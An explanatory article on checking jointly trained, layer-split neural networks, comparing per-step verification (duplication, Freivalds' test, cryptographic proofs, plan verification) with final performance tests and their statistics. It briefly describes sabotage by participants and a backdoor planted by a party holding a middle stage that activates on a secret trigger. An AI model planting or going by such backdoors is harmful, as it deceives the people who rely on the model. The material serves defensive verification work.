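# Checking a jointly trained model by its final performance or at every training step

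## How a model is trained across several parties

In split training, several organisations or individuals train one neural network together, each holding some of its layers on their own computers. Any participant can spoil the shared model through faulty hardware, a programming mistake, laziness or intent, so people who train with parties they do not trust need to check the result. They can check everyone's computation inside every training step, usually layer by layer (a step-level check), or they can test after training whether the whole model performs as well as they expected (a final performance check), which takes far less work. Whether the final check is enough depends on what can go wrong, which depends on what the parties send one another.

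### One training step

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The calculation passes through a series of layers, and the layers contain parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If the parties group consecutive layers into p stages and write f_1 for the calculation in the first stage, f_2 for the second and so on, the whole network is

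y = f_p(f_{p−1}(… f_1(x) …))

where x is the input and y the output. Each stage needs only the output of the stage before it, which is why different parties can hold different stages.

*Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes the smallest case, in which Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds all the others.

1. Alice runs the input through her layer.
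2. She sends the resulting numbers, the activations, to Bob.
3. Bob runs the activations through his layers, which completes the forward pass. He compares the output with the correct answers to get the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is, and then works backwards through his layers as far as the boundary with Alice's.
4. He sends Alice the gradients at that boundary. These give the rate at which the loss would change if each activation changed slightly.
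5. Alice uses them to finish the backward pass through her own layer.

Each party now has gradients for its own parameters and can adjust those parameters slightly to lower the loss. Neither party has seen the other's parameters.

In a simple example, Alice and Bob each hold one parameter of a network. Alice multiplies her input by a = 1, and Bob multiplies what he receives by b = 3. The input is 2 and the correct answer is 10. Alice sends the activation 2, and Bob gets an output of 6, which is 4 too low. The loss, half the squared error, is 8. Bob's gradient for b is −4 × 2 = −8, and the gradient he sends to Alice is −4 × 3 = −12. Alice multiplies that by her input to get a gradient of −24 for a. If each subtracts a hundredth of the gradient from their parameter, b becomes 3.08, a becomes 1.24, and the loss falls to about 2.8.

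Suppose Bob sends +12 instead. Alice follows the procedure exactly, but her parameter a drops to the wrong value, 0.76, and the loss rises to about 14.1. A false message in split training damages the work of honest parties as well as the sender's own stage.

Real runs repeat this step many thousands of times with far more parties. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which 330 contributed machines helped to train a language model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. Most of these machines had consumer graphics cards and ordinary internet connections. The model had seven stages, and no contributor's machine held more than one. Coordinating programs carried the activations from stage to stage and the gradients back. Pluralis Research, the company that organized the run, kept the first and last stages on computers it controlled. Contributors joined 669 times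 and left 607 times, so Pluralis regularly saved checkpoints (copies of the parameters at a given step) from which newcomers could start.

To judge the result of such a run, the parties need held-out data, which are examples they keep out of training. The model's average error on those examples is the validation loss, and lower is better. Performance on the training data would be a poor guide, since a model can memorise examples it has seen.

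### Why parties share a model

Martic and colleagues propose splitting a model's layers among several parties so that nobody can run or train it without all the others. They call this shared governance, meaning that every party has to consent to every forward and backward pass. Cryptography can give stronger guarantees. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, and secure multiparty computation divides each number into shares that reveal nothing on their own. But by estimates they collected, a multiplication takes more than 1,000 times as much computation under homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times as much under multiparty computation, which also requires heavy communication. They ruled out both because training a large network consists mostly of multiplications. Splitting the model adds very little computation but protects less, since a party with the rest of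 the model can retrain a missing layer. In their image-recognition tests, this took about 40% of the computation used for the original training.

Other groups split models because none of them could afford the training alone. In *Sentinel*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) cite a cost of $4 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and point to the many underused consumer graphics cards around the world. Such a card can hold only a few layers of a model with billions of parameters. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) add that supporters of pooled training want contributors to own the models collectively, as a counterweight to the largest computing companies, and hope to use private data that its owners would never give to a central developer.

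The two aims can go together. Avraham and colleagues argue that if no contributor has the full set of parameters, the model's value stays with the group that made it, which gives people a reason to contribute. This arrangement also requires the group to admit strangers and, in many cases, pay them, which is much riskier than training between two institutions with a contract.

### Splitting by layers and splitting by data

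Engineers call the division by layers pipeline parallelism because batches of data move through the stages as if along a production line. The older and better-studied alternative is data parallelism, in which every party trains a complete copy of the model on a different portion of the data. The parties then combine their changes so that the copies stay the same.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used data parallelism to train a 72-billion-parameter language model with unvetted participants. In each round, each participant took 30 training steps on its own data and published a compressed record of how its parameters had changed. Everyone downloaded the selected records, averaged them and applied the average to their copy of the model. Before averaging, the system rescaled the records relative to their median size so that no participant could dominate the result by submitting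 a very large change.

This rescaling is a mild form of robust averaging, the usual defence in data parallelism. Stronger forms discard the submissions that differ most from the rest, or replace the average with a median. They work because all participants start each round with the same parameters and do the same job on broadly similar data, so honest submissions should resemble one another. As long as most participants are honest, a bad submission stands out or is at least outvoted.

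In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) note that when pipeline parallelism uses a single pipeline, only one party computes a given stage, so there is nothing to compare its output with. Outputs from different stages come from different layers, and averaging them would be meaningless. Adding a second or third copy of each stage helps only to a limited extent, because the copies normally process different examples and activations vary more with the data than gradients do. Replacing each copy's activations with the median across copies would pass on numbers that described none of the examples. For a true comparison, two parties have to process the same example with the same parameters, which uses half of the computing power for repetition.

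In data parallelism, the combining step is a natural place to stop a bad message before it affects anyone's parameters, whereas the next stage in a pipeline has to use whatever arrives. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that a false activation affects the forward pass of every later stage and the backward pass of every stage, and that the error can grow as it spreads. It may become noticeable only several stages later, making an honest party appear to be at fault.

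Lu and colleagues go further and argue that an honest stage could not distinguish even a message of all zeros from genuine work. This seems too strong, because a monitor that compares each message with earlier ones would detect the zeros at once. Dolatabadi and colleagues built monitors that work this way. The argument is more convincing for false messages with ordinary-looking values.

Large runs often use both kinds of parallelism. In the *Agora* run, many machines held copies of the same stage and periodically averaged their parameters. A robust average could protect that exchange, but not the activations and gradients sent between stages.

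### What can go wrong

Some faults are accidental. Hardware often fails in large training runs, and Avraham and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model. Most such failures stop the work, and the operators restart from a checkpoint. Silent data corruption is harder to deal with because a chip returns a wrong result without any sign of an error. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, note that Meta attributed six interruptions in the same period to this cause, a count that includes only the cases that were detected.

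Software errors can be just as hard to notice. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a bug in the training of SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter language model. The bug was in the code for tensor parallelism, which divides the arithmetic within each layer among several processors. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), every processor had started from the same random seed when each should have had its own. By the time the developers traced the cause, the model had trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and was doing worse than they expected. They had to start the run again.

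A participant may also skip the work. Where contributors earn money or a share of the model, they have an incentive to send something that takes little effort but passes for a contribution. In split training, they could send the same numbers at every step. In the *Covenant-72B* run, one worry was that participants would copy each other's submissions. The organisers assigned each participant specific data to train on, and a validator measured how much each submission lowered the loss on that data and on other data. A participant whose submission lowered the loss more on the other data got a negative score, since they had probably not trained on the assigned data.

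Sabotage aims to make the model worse or stop it from learning at all. Dolatabadi and colleagues tried this on a 0.6-billion-parameter language model spread over 128 machines. In most stages, they made three of every eight machines malicious and had them send altered activations and gradients. Without checking, the attack severely disrupted training.

Finally, a participant can plant a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that a party holding a single middle stage can do this while barely changing the validation loss.

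### Correct training and a good model

The parties might want to check that they trained the model exactly as specified, with the right data, order and arithmetic (process correctness), or that the trained model performs well enough, however they trained it (outcome adequacy). A step-level check addresses process correctness, while a final performance check addresses outcome adequacy. The final check gives only indirect evidence about the process, because a model can have either property without the other.

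Ma and colleagues found that training on faulty machines can still produce good models. They obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent errors, and fine-tuned an existing language model, Mistral-7B, to answer multiple-choice questions on each of them and on a healthy machine. They had set up the software so that healthy machines always gave identical results, so any difference came from the faults. Most of the models from faulty machines did about as well as the one from the healthy machine. In a separate test, the worst machine had produced gradients that were off by up to 5.1% of their proper size, yet its model scored 87.1% on one set of questions, OpenbookQA, against 83.8% for the healthy machine. When the researchers shuffled the training data differently on a healthy machine, the model scored 86.3%, so the errors affected the score about as much as a reshuffle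 did.

The same faults can also ruin a model. On another of the 15 machines, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a different question set, CosmosQA. The resulting model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 90.8% right. Jumps earlier in training did little harm because the model had time to recover. In *TrainSDC* (2026), researchers injected errors and also found that some fade as training continues while others do lasting damage. A normal-looking loss does not prove that an error has faded. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports faults that left the training loss looking normal but still led to models with different parameters and different behaviour. Knowing that the training process was incorrect is therefore not enough to judge the model's quality, which has to be measured.

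Correct training can also produce a poor model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes. Runs of the same size used the same code, data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which fixed the starting parameters and the make-up of the batches. Nearly all of them turned out much alike, but two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, had sudden jumps in the loss and ended as outliers in accuracy. Nobody had tampered with these two runs, and a check of each step against the specification would presumably have passed them both. If several parties had shared one of those runs, the disappointing score would have led them to look for a culprit when nobody was at fault.

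The SmolLM3 bug is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as the specification. The model's developers intended each processor to have a different seed, and by that standard the training was wrong from the start. But the machines ran the code as written. A checker who repeated the training steps with the same code would have got the same numbers and approved a trillion tokens of training. The bug was discovered because the model performed poorly.

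## Recomputing or proving every layer at every step

The strictest safeguard is to check each stage's output before the next stage uses it. In the earlier example, Bob sent Alice a gradient of +12 instead of −12. A checker who repeated his calculation would have rejected the message before Alice changed her parameter. If the parties start from the agreed parameters and data, and every calculation passes such a check, they must end up with the model that their specification leads to, so the checks establish process correctness. They also expose a fault as it happens and narrow down its location, so the parties can repeat one step instead of searching through weeks of training.

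A checker can repeat the work, test it with random numbers or require a cryptographic proof. These methods take anywhere from a small fraction of the original computation to, by one estimate, hundreds of thousands of times as much.

### Repeating each stage's work

Two parties can compare results only if both can do the same calculation. In *Position* (2024), a revision of their 2023 paper on decentralized training, Lu, Dai and colleagues therefore give every party a copy of the previous stage's layers as well as its own. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol hold three consecutive stages in the middle of a model.

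1. Bob sends Carol both the activations he received from Alice and the activations he produced from them.
2. Carol runs the first set through her copy of Bob's layers and checks that she gets the second.
3. Alice sends her activations to Carol as well as to Bob, and Carol checks that Bob started from them. Without this comparison, Bob could make up an input and send the output that really follows from it.
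4. If both comparisons succeed, Carol runs her own layers. Otherwise she raises an alert, and the organiser can repeat the step.

The backward pass works the same way in the opposite direction.

An alert could mean that Bob cheated, that Carol raised a false alarm, or that Alice sent different numbers to Bob and Carol. Lu and colleagues suggest routing all messages through a trusted server, which rules out Alice but not Bob or Carol. The server then skips both of them for that step and passes Alice's activations straight to the stage after Carol's. To find out which of them was at fault, someone trustworthy would have to repeat Bob's calculation.

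Lu and colleagues claim that the scheme detects all tampering. They support this with a logical argument but did not measure detection in their experiments. The argument assumes that only one stage is dishonest and that the first and last stages are trustworthy. If Bob and Carol cooperate, Bob can send false activations, and Carol can process them correctly without raising an alert. The next party checks only Carol's processing, so it finds no error.

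The experiments tested how well training recovers when the server skips the suspects. In one, the researchers fine-tuned BLOOM, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on abstracts of scientific papers while an attacker flipped the signs of activations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 59 without an attack to 818 with one. With the defence it was 28, better than without an attack. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked model overfitted, meaning that it learned its training examples too closely, and that skipping layers reduced this. The defence clearly prevented a collapse, but the baseline was too weak to tell whether the defence also makes the model worse.

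The loss of speed is easier to estimate. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that with 320 machines, 160 would do the training and 160 would repeat it. They put the resulting speed at 6,483 tokens per second, against 12,966 for their own system, which monitors message statistics instead of repeating work. The first figure is exactly half the second, and they call the comparison conceptual, so they probably calculated it rather than measured it. At half speed, the 40-day *Agora* run would have taken 80 days on the same machines. They credit duplication with perfect detection, while their own system missed about 13% of the malicious behaviour in the same comparison.

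Duplication also needs more memory, which is a problem when a consumer graphics card can hold only a few layers. And it weakens shared governance, because Carol now has Bob's parameters. If ten parties each hold their own stage and a copy of the previous one, five of them can assemble the whole model.

### Why honest machines disagree

Carol's comparison assumes that two honest machines get the same answer. They often do not, because most training uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation.

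Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. Both calculations follow the machine's rules, although the exact sum is 100.8.

Real machines keep more digits, but they also add up thousands of numbers at a time. A graphics card divides a long sum among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that forcing a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight identical cards by only 1.6% to 8.2%. Fixing the order has a much larger effect under tensor parallelism, because the processors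 that share a layer constantly combine partial sums. The settings that fix the order there cut communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

Fixing the order is also harder when volunteers use different hardware. Lu and colleagues used four models of graphics card in their experiments. Their claim of perfect detection depends on an exact comparison of results, which honest results from different cards would probably often fail.

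Carol could accept small differences, but this would also let Bob alter his results within the tolerance. In the three-digit example, a tolerance of 1 would let her accept both 100 and 101, so Bob could send 101 whenever he had computed 100, and she would have no grounds to object.

One such change hardly matters, but Bob can make many and choose their direction. Suppose the next stage multiplies each of 10,000 activations by +1 or −1 and adds up the results, and Carol tolerates an error of up to 0.001 in each activation. Ordinary rounding errors have random signs and mostly cancel, so even errors of the full 0.001 would typically change the sum by only about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. If Bob matches the sign of each error to the multiplier, the errors add up and change the sum by 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, a hundred times as much, with every activation still within the tolerance. Bob does not have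 Carol's parameters, but the gradients she sends back could help him guess the signs.

A tighter tolerance would limit the damage but cause more false alarms. Alternatively, the first machine could record how it rounded so that the second can round the same way.

### Testing a matrix product with random numbers

Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication, and a checker can test a matrix product without redoing the multiplication by using Freivalds' algorithm, named after the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose a worker multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and reports the answer C. The checker draws a vector r of n random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two are equal.

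The check needs fewer multiplications because it computes A(Br) rather than (AB)r, which avoids multiplying two matrices together. The checker multiplies a matrix by a vector three times: B by r, A by the result, and C by r. Each of these takes n² multiplications, while multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes n³. For n = 4,096, the check needs about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

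A wrong answer can still pass by luck. To see how often, let D = AB − C be the error in the worker's answer, so that A(Br) − Cr = Dr. If C is wrong, D has at least one non-zero entry, say d_ij in row i and column j. The ith entry of Dr is then

d_ij r_j + (terms that do not involve r_j)

Suppose the checker draws r_j last. The terms in brackets are then already fixed, and since d_ij is not zero, at most one of the two choices for r_j can make the whole expression zero. The check therefore misses a wrong answer with probability at most 1/2, or at most 1/2^k with k independent vectors. Using twenty vectors brings this below one in a million and takes about a billion multiplications, less than a sixtieth of the original work.

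A small example shows that the bound of 1/2 is exact. Let A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [2 0; 1 2], written row by row, so that AB = [4 4; 10 8]. A worker reports a matrix C with 9 instead of 8 in the last position. With r = (1, 1), the checer gets A(Br) = (8, 18) and Cr = (8, 19) and detects the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (4, 10), because the zero removes the column that contains the error. Half of the possible vectors have a zero in that position, so the checker misses this error with probability 1/2.

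The worker must commit to C before learning r, since a worker who knows r can easily construct a wrong C that passes. The check covers only the multiplication. A stage also applies other functions between its matrix products and then updates its parameters, but these operations take comparatively little computing, so the checker can repeat them. It is harder to know that A and B were the right matrices. A worker who correctly multiplies out-of-date parameters by made-up activations will pass. The checker therefore needs trustworthy copies of the inputs, or an unbroken chain of earlier checks that leads to them.

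In split training over the internet, moving the matrices may take more time than the check saves. At 16 bits per number, three matrices of this size total about 100 megabytes, which take eight seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. A modern graphics card can do the whole multiplication in a few milliseconds. The method makes more sense when the checker is a weak computer with a fast connection to the worker.

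Rounding also makes the two sides of the comparison differ slightly even for honest results, because they add numbers in different orders, so the checker again needs a tolerance. Each entry of Cr combines a whole row of C, including the rounding errors of thousands of entries, which can hide a small change to one entry. Whole-number arithmetic has no rounding, so the bound holds exactly, which is one reason cryptographers use it.

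### Cryptographic proofs of training

With a cryptographic proof, the worker can convince a checker that a calculation is correct without handing over the parameters or the data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe how these proofs usually work. The worker first publishes commitments, short fingerprints that tie the worker to particular parameters, data and intermediate results. The worker then expresses the training step as equations in whole numbers modulo a prime, so that every calculation has one exact answer. For matrix products, the checker issues random challenges over several rounds, much as in Freivalds' check, and a false answer will almost certainly fail. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the worker shows that every input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs.

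If the proof is valid, the checker knows that the forward pass, backward pass and update followed the agreed rules on the committed data. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else. This would suit shared governance because Bob could prove his work to Carol without giving her a copy of his layers.

Producing the proof is slow because the worker has to account for every intermediate value, and many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits where training uses 16 or 8. Early work used small networks. *zkDL* (2023) describes a system that needed less than a second per training step for a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes per step on the image-recognition network VGG-11. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), whose comparison uses batches of 16 images,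 notes that this was a simplified VGG-11, also with 10 million parameters.

More recent systems handle much larger models by proving less of the training. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step on a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. Preparing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, so the slowest model needed more than 13 minutes in all. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

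*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports shorter times for the same kind of training, at 16.8 seconds per step, or 31.2 seconds when the added matrices have twice the rank. Xia and colleagues could not find the model size for these figures, which makes them hard to compare with the others. The system also merges the proofs of all the steps into one proof that a laptop can check in about 0.2 seconds.

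Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a *VeriLoRA* step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, the *Agora* run would have taken about 110 years instead of 40 days if each step had to be proved before the next began. Additional machines could prove many steps in parallel, but training would then run ahead of the checks, and the parties could no longer catch a fault before it spread. Proving may be even more demanding when all of a model's parameters are trained. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that, for the largest models, it would take about 500,000 times the resources of training. Their own proposal would add only 2% to 10% to the resources needed for training, but it would prove only a random sample of the work, and they have not yet built it.

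They also make the more basic objection that existing proofs describe a whole-number version of the calculation, while graphics cards train in floating-point arithmetic. A valid proof therefore doesn't show that the card did exactly what its owner claims, unless the parties also train in the proof's arithmetic. Exact arithmetic makes honest machines agree, but it does so by changing the calculation.

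*Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues, 2025) also applies cryptographic proofs to split training. It divides ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, between clients with the first layers and a server with the rest. A zk-SNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the checker can verify without further exchanges with the prover. The sender attaches one to each set of activations and each set of gradients, and the receiver discards any message without a valid proof.

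They prove only that W′ = W + K·U, where W and W′ are the values before and after an update, U is a party's contribution and K is its weight. This shows that someone added the contribution correctly, but not that it came from running real data through the agreed layers. A client could make up U and still obtain a valid proof, so the proof does not support their conclusion that it guarantees honest calculation in both directions. Each proof also covers only one party's contribution, and W, W′ and K are public, so anyone could calculate U as (W′ − W)/K, apart from rounding. Even this limited proof slowed training, and larger equations slowed it more.

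Liang and colleagues avoid the work of proving each step by leaving training out of the proof. The trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that data. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, regardless of how long training had lasted. This is a final performance check with a cryptographic guarantee that the trainer reported the score honestly, but it does not verify how the trainer arrived at the model.

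### Proving the plan before the run

Some faults are in the instructions before any machine starts work. Engineers usually define a model as if it would run on one enormous computer, and software then turns the definition into a plan for thousands of processors. Suppose a layer has to calculate 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26, and the plan assigns one product to each of two processors. The plan must also include an instruction to add the results. Without it, one processor continues with 6 and the other with 20.

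*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks for such mistakes before the run. It represents the original definition and the distributed plan as two networks of operations, with symbols in place of numbers. An automated solver then tries to prove that both give the same result for every possible input. The plan covers a complete training step, including the backward pass and the parameter update.

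A direct proof for a model with billions of parameters would be infeasible, so TrainVerify divides the model into short sections and proves each one separately. It connects the sections using a record of where the plan has sent each piece of data. It also shrinks the matrices. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, so the solver can work on a very small example, and the researchers prove that the result holds at full size.

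On one 32-core server, the system verified a plan for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in about 12 minutes. It took eight hours for the 405-billion-parameter version on 8,192 processors. The parties verify the plan only once, however long the run lasts, whereas duplication and cryptographic proofs add computation at every step.

The researchers also recreated 14 real bugs from three training frameworks, and TrainVerify caught each one within a minute. The bugs included missing communication between processors, wrongly divided operations and incorrect scaling of the loss. An engineer who ran the distributed and single-machine versions side by side might have mistaken some of these bugs for ordinary rounding differences. The solver avoids this confusion because it works with symbols, which have no rounding error.

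The proof covers the plan and assumes that the machines will carry it out correctly, so it cannot catch a chip that returns wrong results or a participant who sends false activations or skips the work. It also does not cover errors in the low-level code for individual operations, in the communication software or in memory handling, or the gradual build-up of rounding errors. Because TrainVerify treats the original model definition as correct, it would approve a faithful plan for a badly designed model. It would probably have missed the SmolLM3 bug too, since the plan describes a training step and the developers' software had set the faulty random seeds before the first step.

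## What a final performance check can establish

A final performance check takes very little work. Testing a model on ten thousand questions of 100 tokens each involves a million tokens, whereas SmolLM3's developers had trained on a trillion before they found their bug. No party has to repeat another's calculations or hand over its layers.

Martic and colleagues study whether a party could retrain the layers it lacks, and do not discuss checking another party's training by testing the finished model. They note that an attacker might inject training data, but do not say whether such a test would reveal it.

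The case for relying on a final check rests on five premises:

1. Any fault that matters changes the measured performance by more than chance would.
2. The test includes the kinds of input on which the fault has its effect.
3. The model that the parties test is the model they go on to use.
4. The parties have a sound baseline, meaning a good estimate of how well an honestly trained model would have done.
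5. The parties can afford to discover a fault only at the end, even if they never learn who caused it.

If all five conditions hold, the parties can judge the model by its score, regardless of how it was trained. Each condition can fail separately. For example, a test that never includes a backdoor's rare trigger won't detect the backdoor. And if the model fails its test after 40 days of training, the parties may have only an old checkpoint and a list of participants who might have caused the failure.

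With ordinary software, the tested program is usually the one people use. This may not hold in split training, because Bob still has his layers on his own computer after the test. He could run honestly trained layers during the test and switch to different ones afterwards. The commitment in Liang and colleagues' scheme would prevent a switch during the test, but to rule out a later one, users would need evidence that each new answer comes from the same parameters. Honest parties can also end up running a different model from the one they tested if they test the full model and then compress it to make it cheaper to run.

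### How large a drop a test can detect

Suppose the parties expect 80% accuracy and test the model on 10,000 randomly chosen questions. The score depends partly on which questions they happen to draw. Its standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points.

The parties have to choose a pass mark. If they are willing to reject 5% of honest models by mistake, they can set it 1.645 standard errors below 80%, at about 79.3%, because 5% of a normal distribution lies below that point. A spoiled model whose true accuracy was exactly 79.3% would still pass half the time. For an 80% chance of catching it (the test's power), its true accuracy has to be another 0.84 standard errors lower. The smallest drop that the test detects this reliably is therefore

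(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 point.

If the true drop is only half a point, the model fails the test about 35% of the time.

This calculation assumes that every honest run would end with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, but runs with different random seeds produce slightly different models. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the two sources of variation combine to √(0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.64 points, and the smallest reliably detectable drop rises to about 1.6 points. Adding questions reduces only the 0.4, so the detectable drop cannot fall below 2.487 × 0.5, or about 1.2 points.

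| Test questions | Detectable drop if honest runs are identical | Detectable drop if honest runs vary by 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 1.2 points |

Measuring how much honest runs vary requires training the model several times, which is hard for parties who could barely afford one run. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.34 to 0.91, so the smallest detectable drop could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.3 points. The scores may also not follow a normal distribution. A pass mark based on eight of the ten largest *PolyPythias* models would probably have rejected the other two, which were honest outliers.

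Adding benchmarks also makes a false alarm more likely. If the parties use 20 independent benchmarks with a 5% false-alarm rate on each, an honestly trained model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Lowering the rate on each benchmark to 0.25% brings the overall rate back to about 5%, but it raises the smallest detectable drop on each from 1.6 to about 2.3 points.

A pass also gives limited assurance. With a pass mark of 79.3%, a model with a true accuracy of 79% passes about one time in five, even without any variation between runs. If the parties need to be sure that the accuracy is above 79%, they should set the pass mark at about 79.7%, so that a model with 79% accuracy passes only 5% of the time. An honest model with 80% accuracy would then fail about one time in five. The choice of pass mark depends on whether it would be worse to throw away a good model or to use a bad one.

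The same arithmetic applies to faults that affect only some inputs. Suppose a fault lowers accuracy from 80% to 30% on legal questions, which make up 1% of the test. Overall accuracy falls by only half a point, and the parties will probably miss it. If they know to score the 100 legal questions separately, they will find about 30 correct answers instead of the expected 80, with a standard error of only about 4, which is enough evidence to detect the fault.

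### Where the expected score comes from

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of a seller who offers a model for $1,000,000 and reports 80% accuracy on a validation set. Shafer suggests comparing the model with a benchmark to decide whether to buy it. An accuracy of 80% may be poor on an easy task but close to the best possible on a task with many ambiguous cases.

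Parties who train a model together have the same problem, since they have never seen the model they would have got without faults. A trusted party can train a smaller version alone and use its score as a minimum. This catches gross failures, because a larger model trained on more data should not do worse than a small one. But if the small model scores 70% and an honest large one would score 80%, sabotage could lower the large model's score by nine points without anyone noticing.

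A small run used for comparison may also have the same fault as the large one. A small version of SmolLM3 trained with the same tensor-parallel code could have had the same seed bug, which would have made the large model's poor score look normal. If the small version had fitted on one processor, it would have needed no tensor parallelism, so it would have avoided the bug and given a useful comparison.

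The parties could narrow the gap by training several small models and extrapolating. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers use more computation, and a common formula is

L(C) = E + A / C^b

where C is the amount of computation, E is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and A and b are constants that the developers fit to the small runs. Suppose three trusted runs, each with ten times as much computation as the one before, have losses of 3.40, 3.00 and 2.70. The improvements are 0.40 and 0.30, so each is three-quarters of the previous one. If this continues, a run with 100 times as much computation as the largest trusted run should reach a loss of about 2.31.

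If the third run had a slightly unlucky seed and ended at 2.72, the improvements would be 0.40 and 0.28, a ratio of 0.7, and the prediction would become 2.39. An error of 0.02 in one small run would therefore shift the forecast by 0.08. The parties might blame Bob for a shortfall that came from an error in the curve, or miss a real fault because the forecast was too pessimistic. More small runs would help, but the curve may still change at sizes that nobody has tried. In *PolyPythias*, the sudden jumps in loss occurred at the largest size, so the smaller models would not have shown them.

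The parties cannot rely on a forecast of the loss alone to predict accuracy on a particular task, because two models with the same average loss can make different mistakes. They would need a separate curve for each ability they care about.

The simplest baseline is a contractual threshold, a score the parties agree on before training. It avoids arguments about what an honest run would have achieved, and it suits a group that needs the model for a known purpose. If a translation service works well enough at 75% accuracy, the group can accept any model that scores higher. But if honest training would have reached 80%, participants could skip work worth up to five points of accuracy and still get paid. A threshold that is too high penalizes honest participants for an optimistic forecast. It also encourages them to train on the test questions, so the parties should keep those secret until training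 is over.

### Checking that training has converged

*VeriDL* (Dong, Zhang and Wang, 2021) avoids the need for an outside baseline by comparing the model with itself after one more round of training. In its setting, a client sends private data to a cloud server for training, and the server might stop early because of a failure or to save money. A third-party verifier has to confirm, without seeing the data, that training finished.

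1. The client signs a digest of the data and gives the signature to the verifier.
2. The server trains the model and reports its average error on the training data, E_1. It then trains for one more round and reports the new error, E_2.
3. The server sends a cryptographic proof that both errors follow from the signed data and the returned model.
4. The verifier checks the proof and accepts the model if |E_1 − E_2| ≤ θ, where θ is a small number fixed in advance.

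The proof uses a bilinear map, a function e with the property that e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab), where g is a publicly known element of a suitable mathematical group. Suppose a private data value is 3 and the network multiplies it by a weight of 4. The server gives the verifier g³ instead of 3. The verifier computes g⁴ and checks that e(g³, g⁴) equals e(g, g)¹², which confirms the product. The verifier needs this method only for calculations that involve the private data, mainly in the first layer and in the comparison with the correct answers, and can compute the layers in between normally. The method protects some data poorly. An image pixel often has only 256 possible values, so a curious verifier could compute g⁰ to g²⁵⁵ and find which one matches each pixel.

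In the experiments, Dong and colleagues replaced the outputs of 1% of the neurons with random values and had the server report false errors or build proofs from them. VeriDL caught every case. Verification was more than 1,000 times as fast as repeating the training on encrypted data. But the networks were small, with four hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each in most tests, and the researchers acknowledge that generating the proofs is slow.

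They also tested servers that save work by storing the weights less precisely or dropping 10% to 25% of them. The compressed models' errors always differed measurably from the full model's, so the check would catch a server that returned a compressed model but reported the full model's error. A server that reported the compressed model's own error would presumably pass, as long as that model had converged.

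Dong and colleagues define a correct model as the one the client would have got by training locally with the same data and settings. Their check establishes much less, because it covers only the last two rounds. Many sets of parameters can have a stable error, and the proof does not show that honest training would have produced the returned set. A stable error can also be high. If θ is 0.001 and the error is falling by 0.0005 per round, the model passes, although another thousand rounds at that rate would lower the error by 0.5. A network that has stopped learning also passes.

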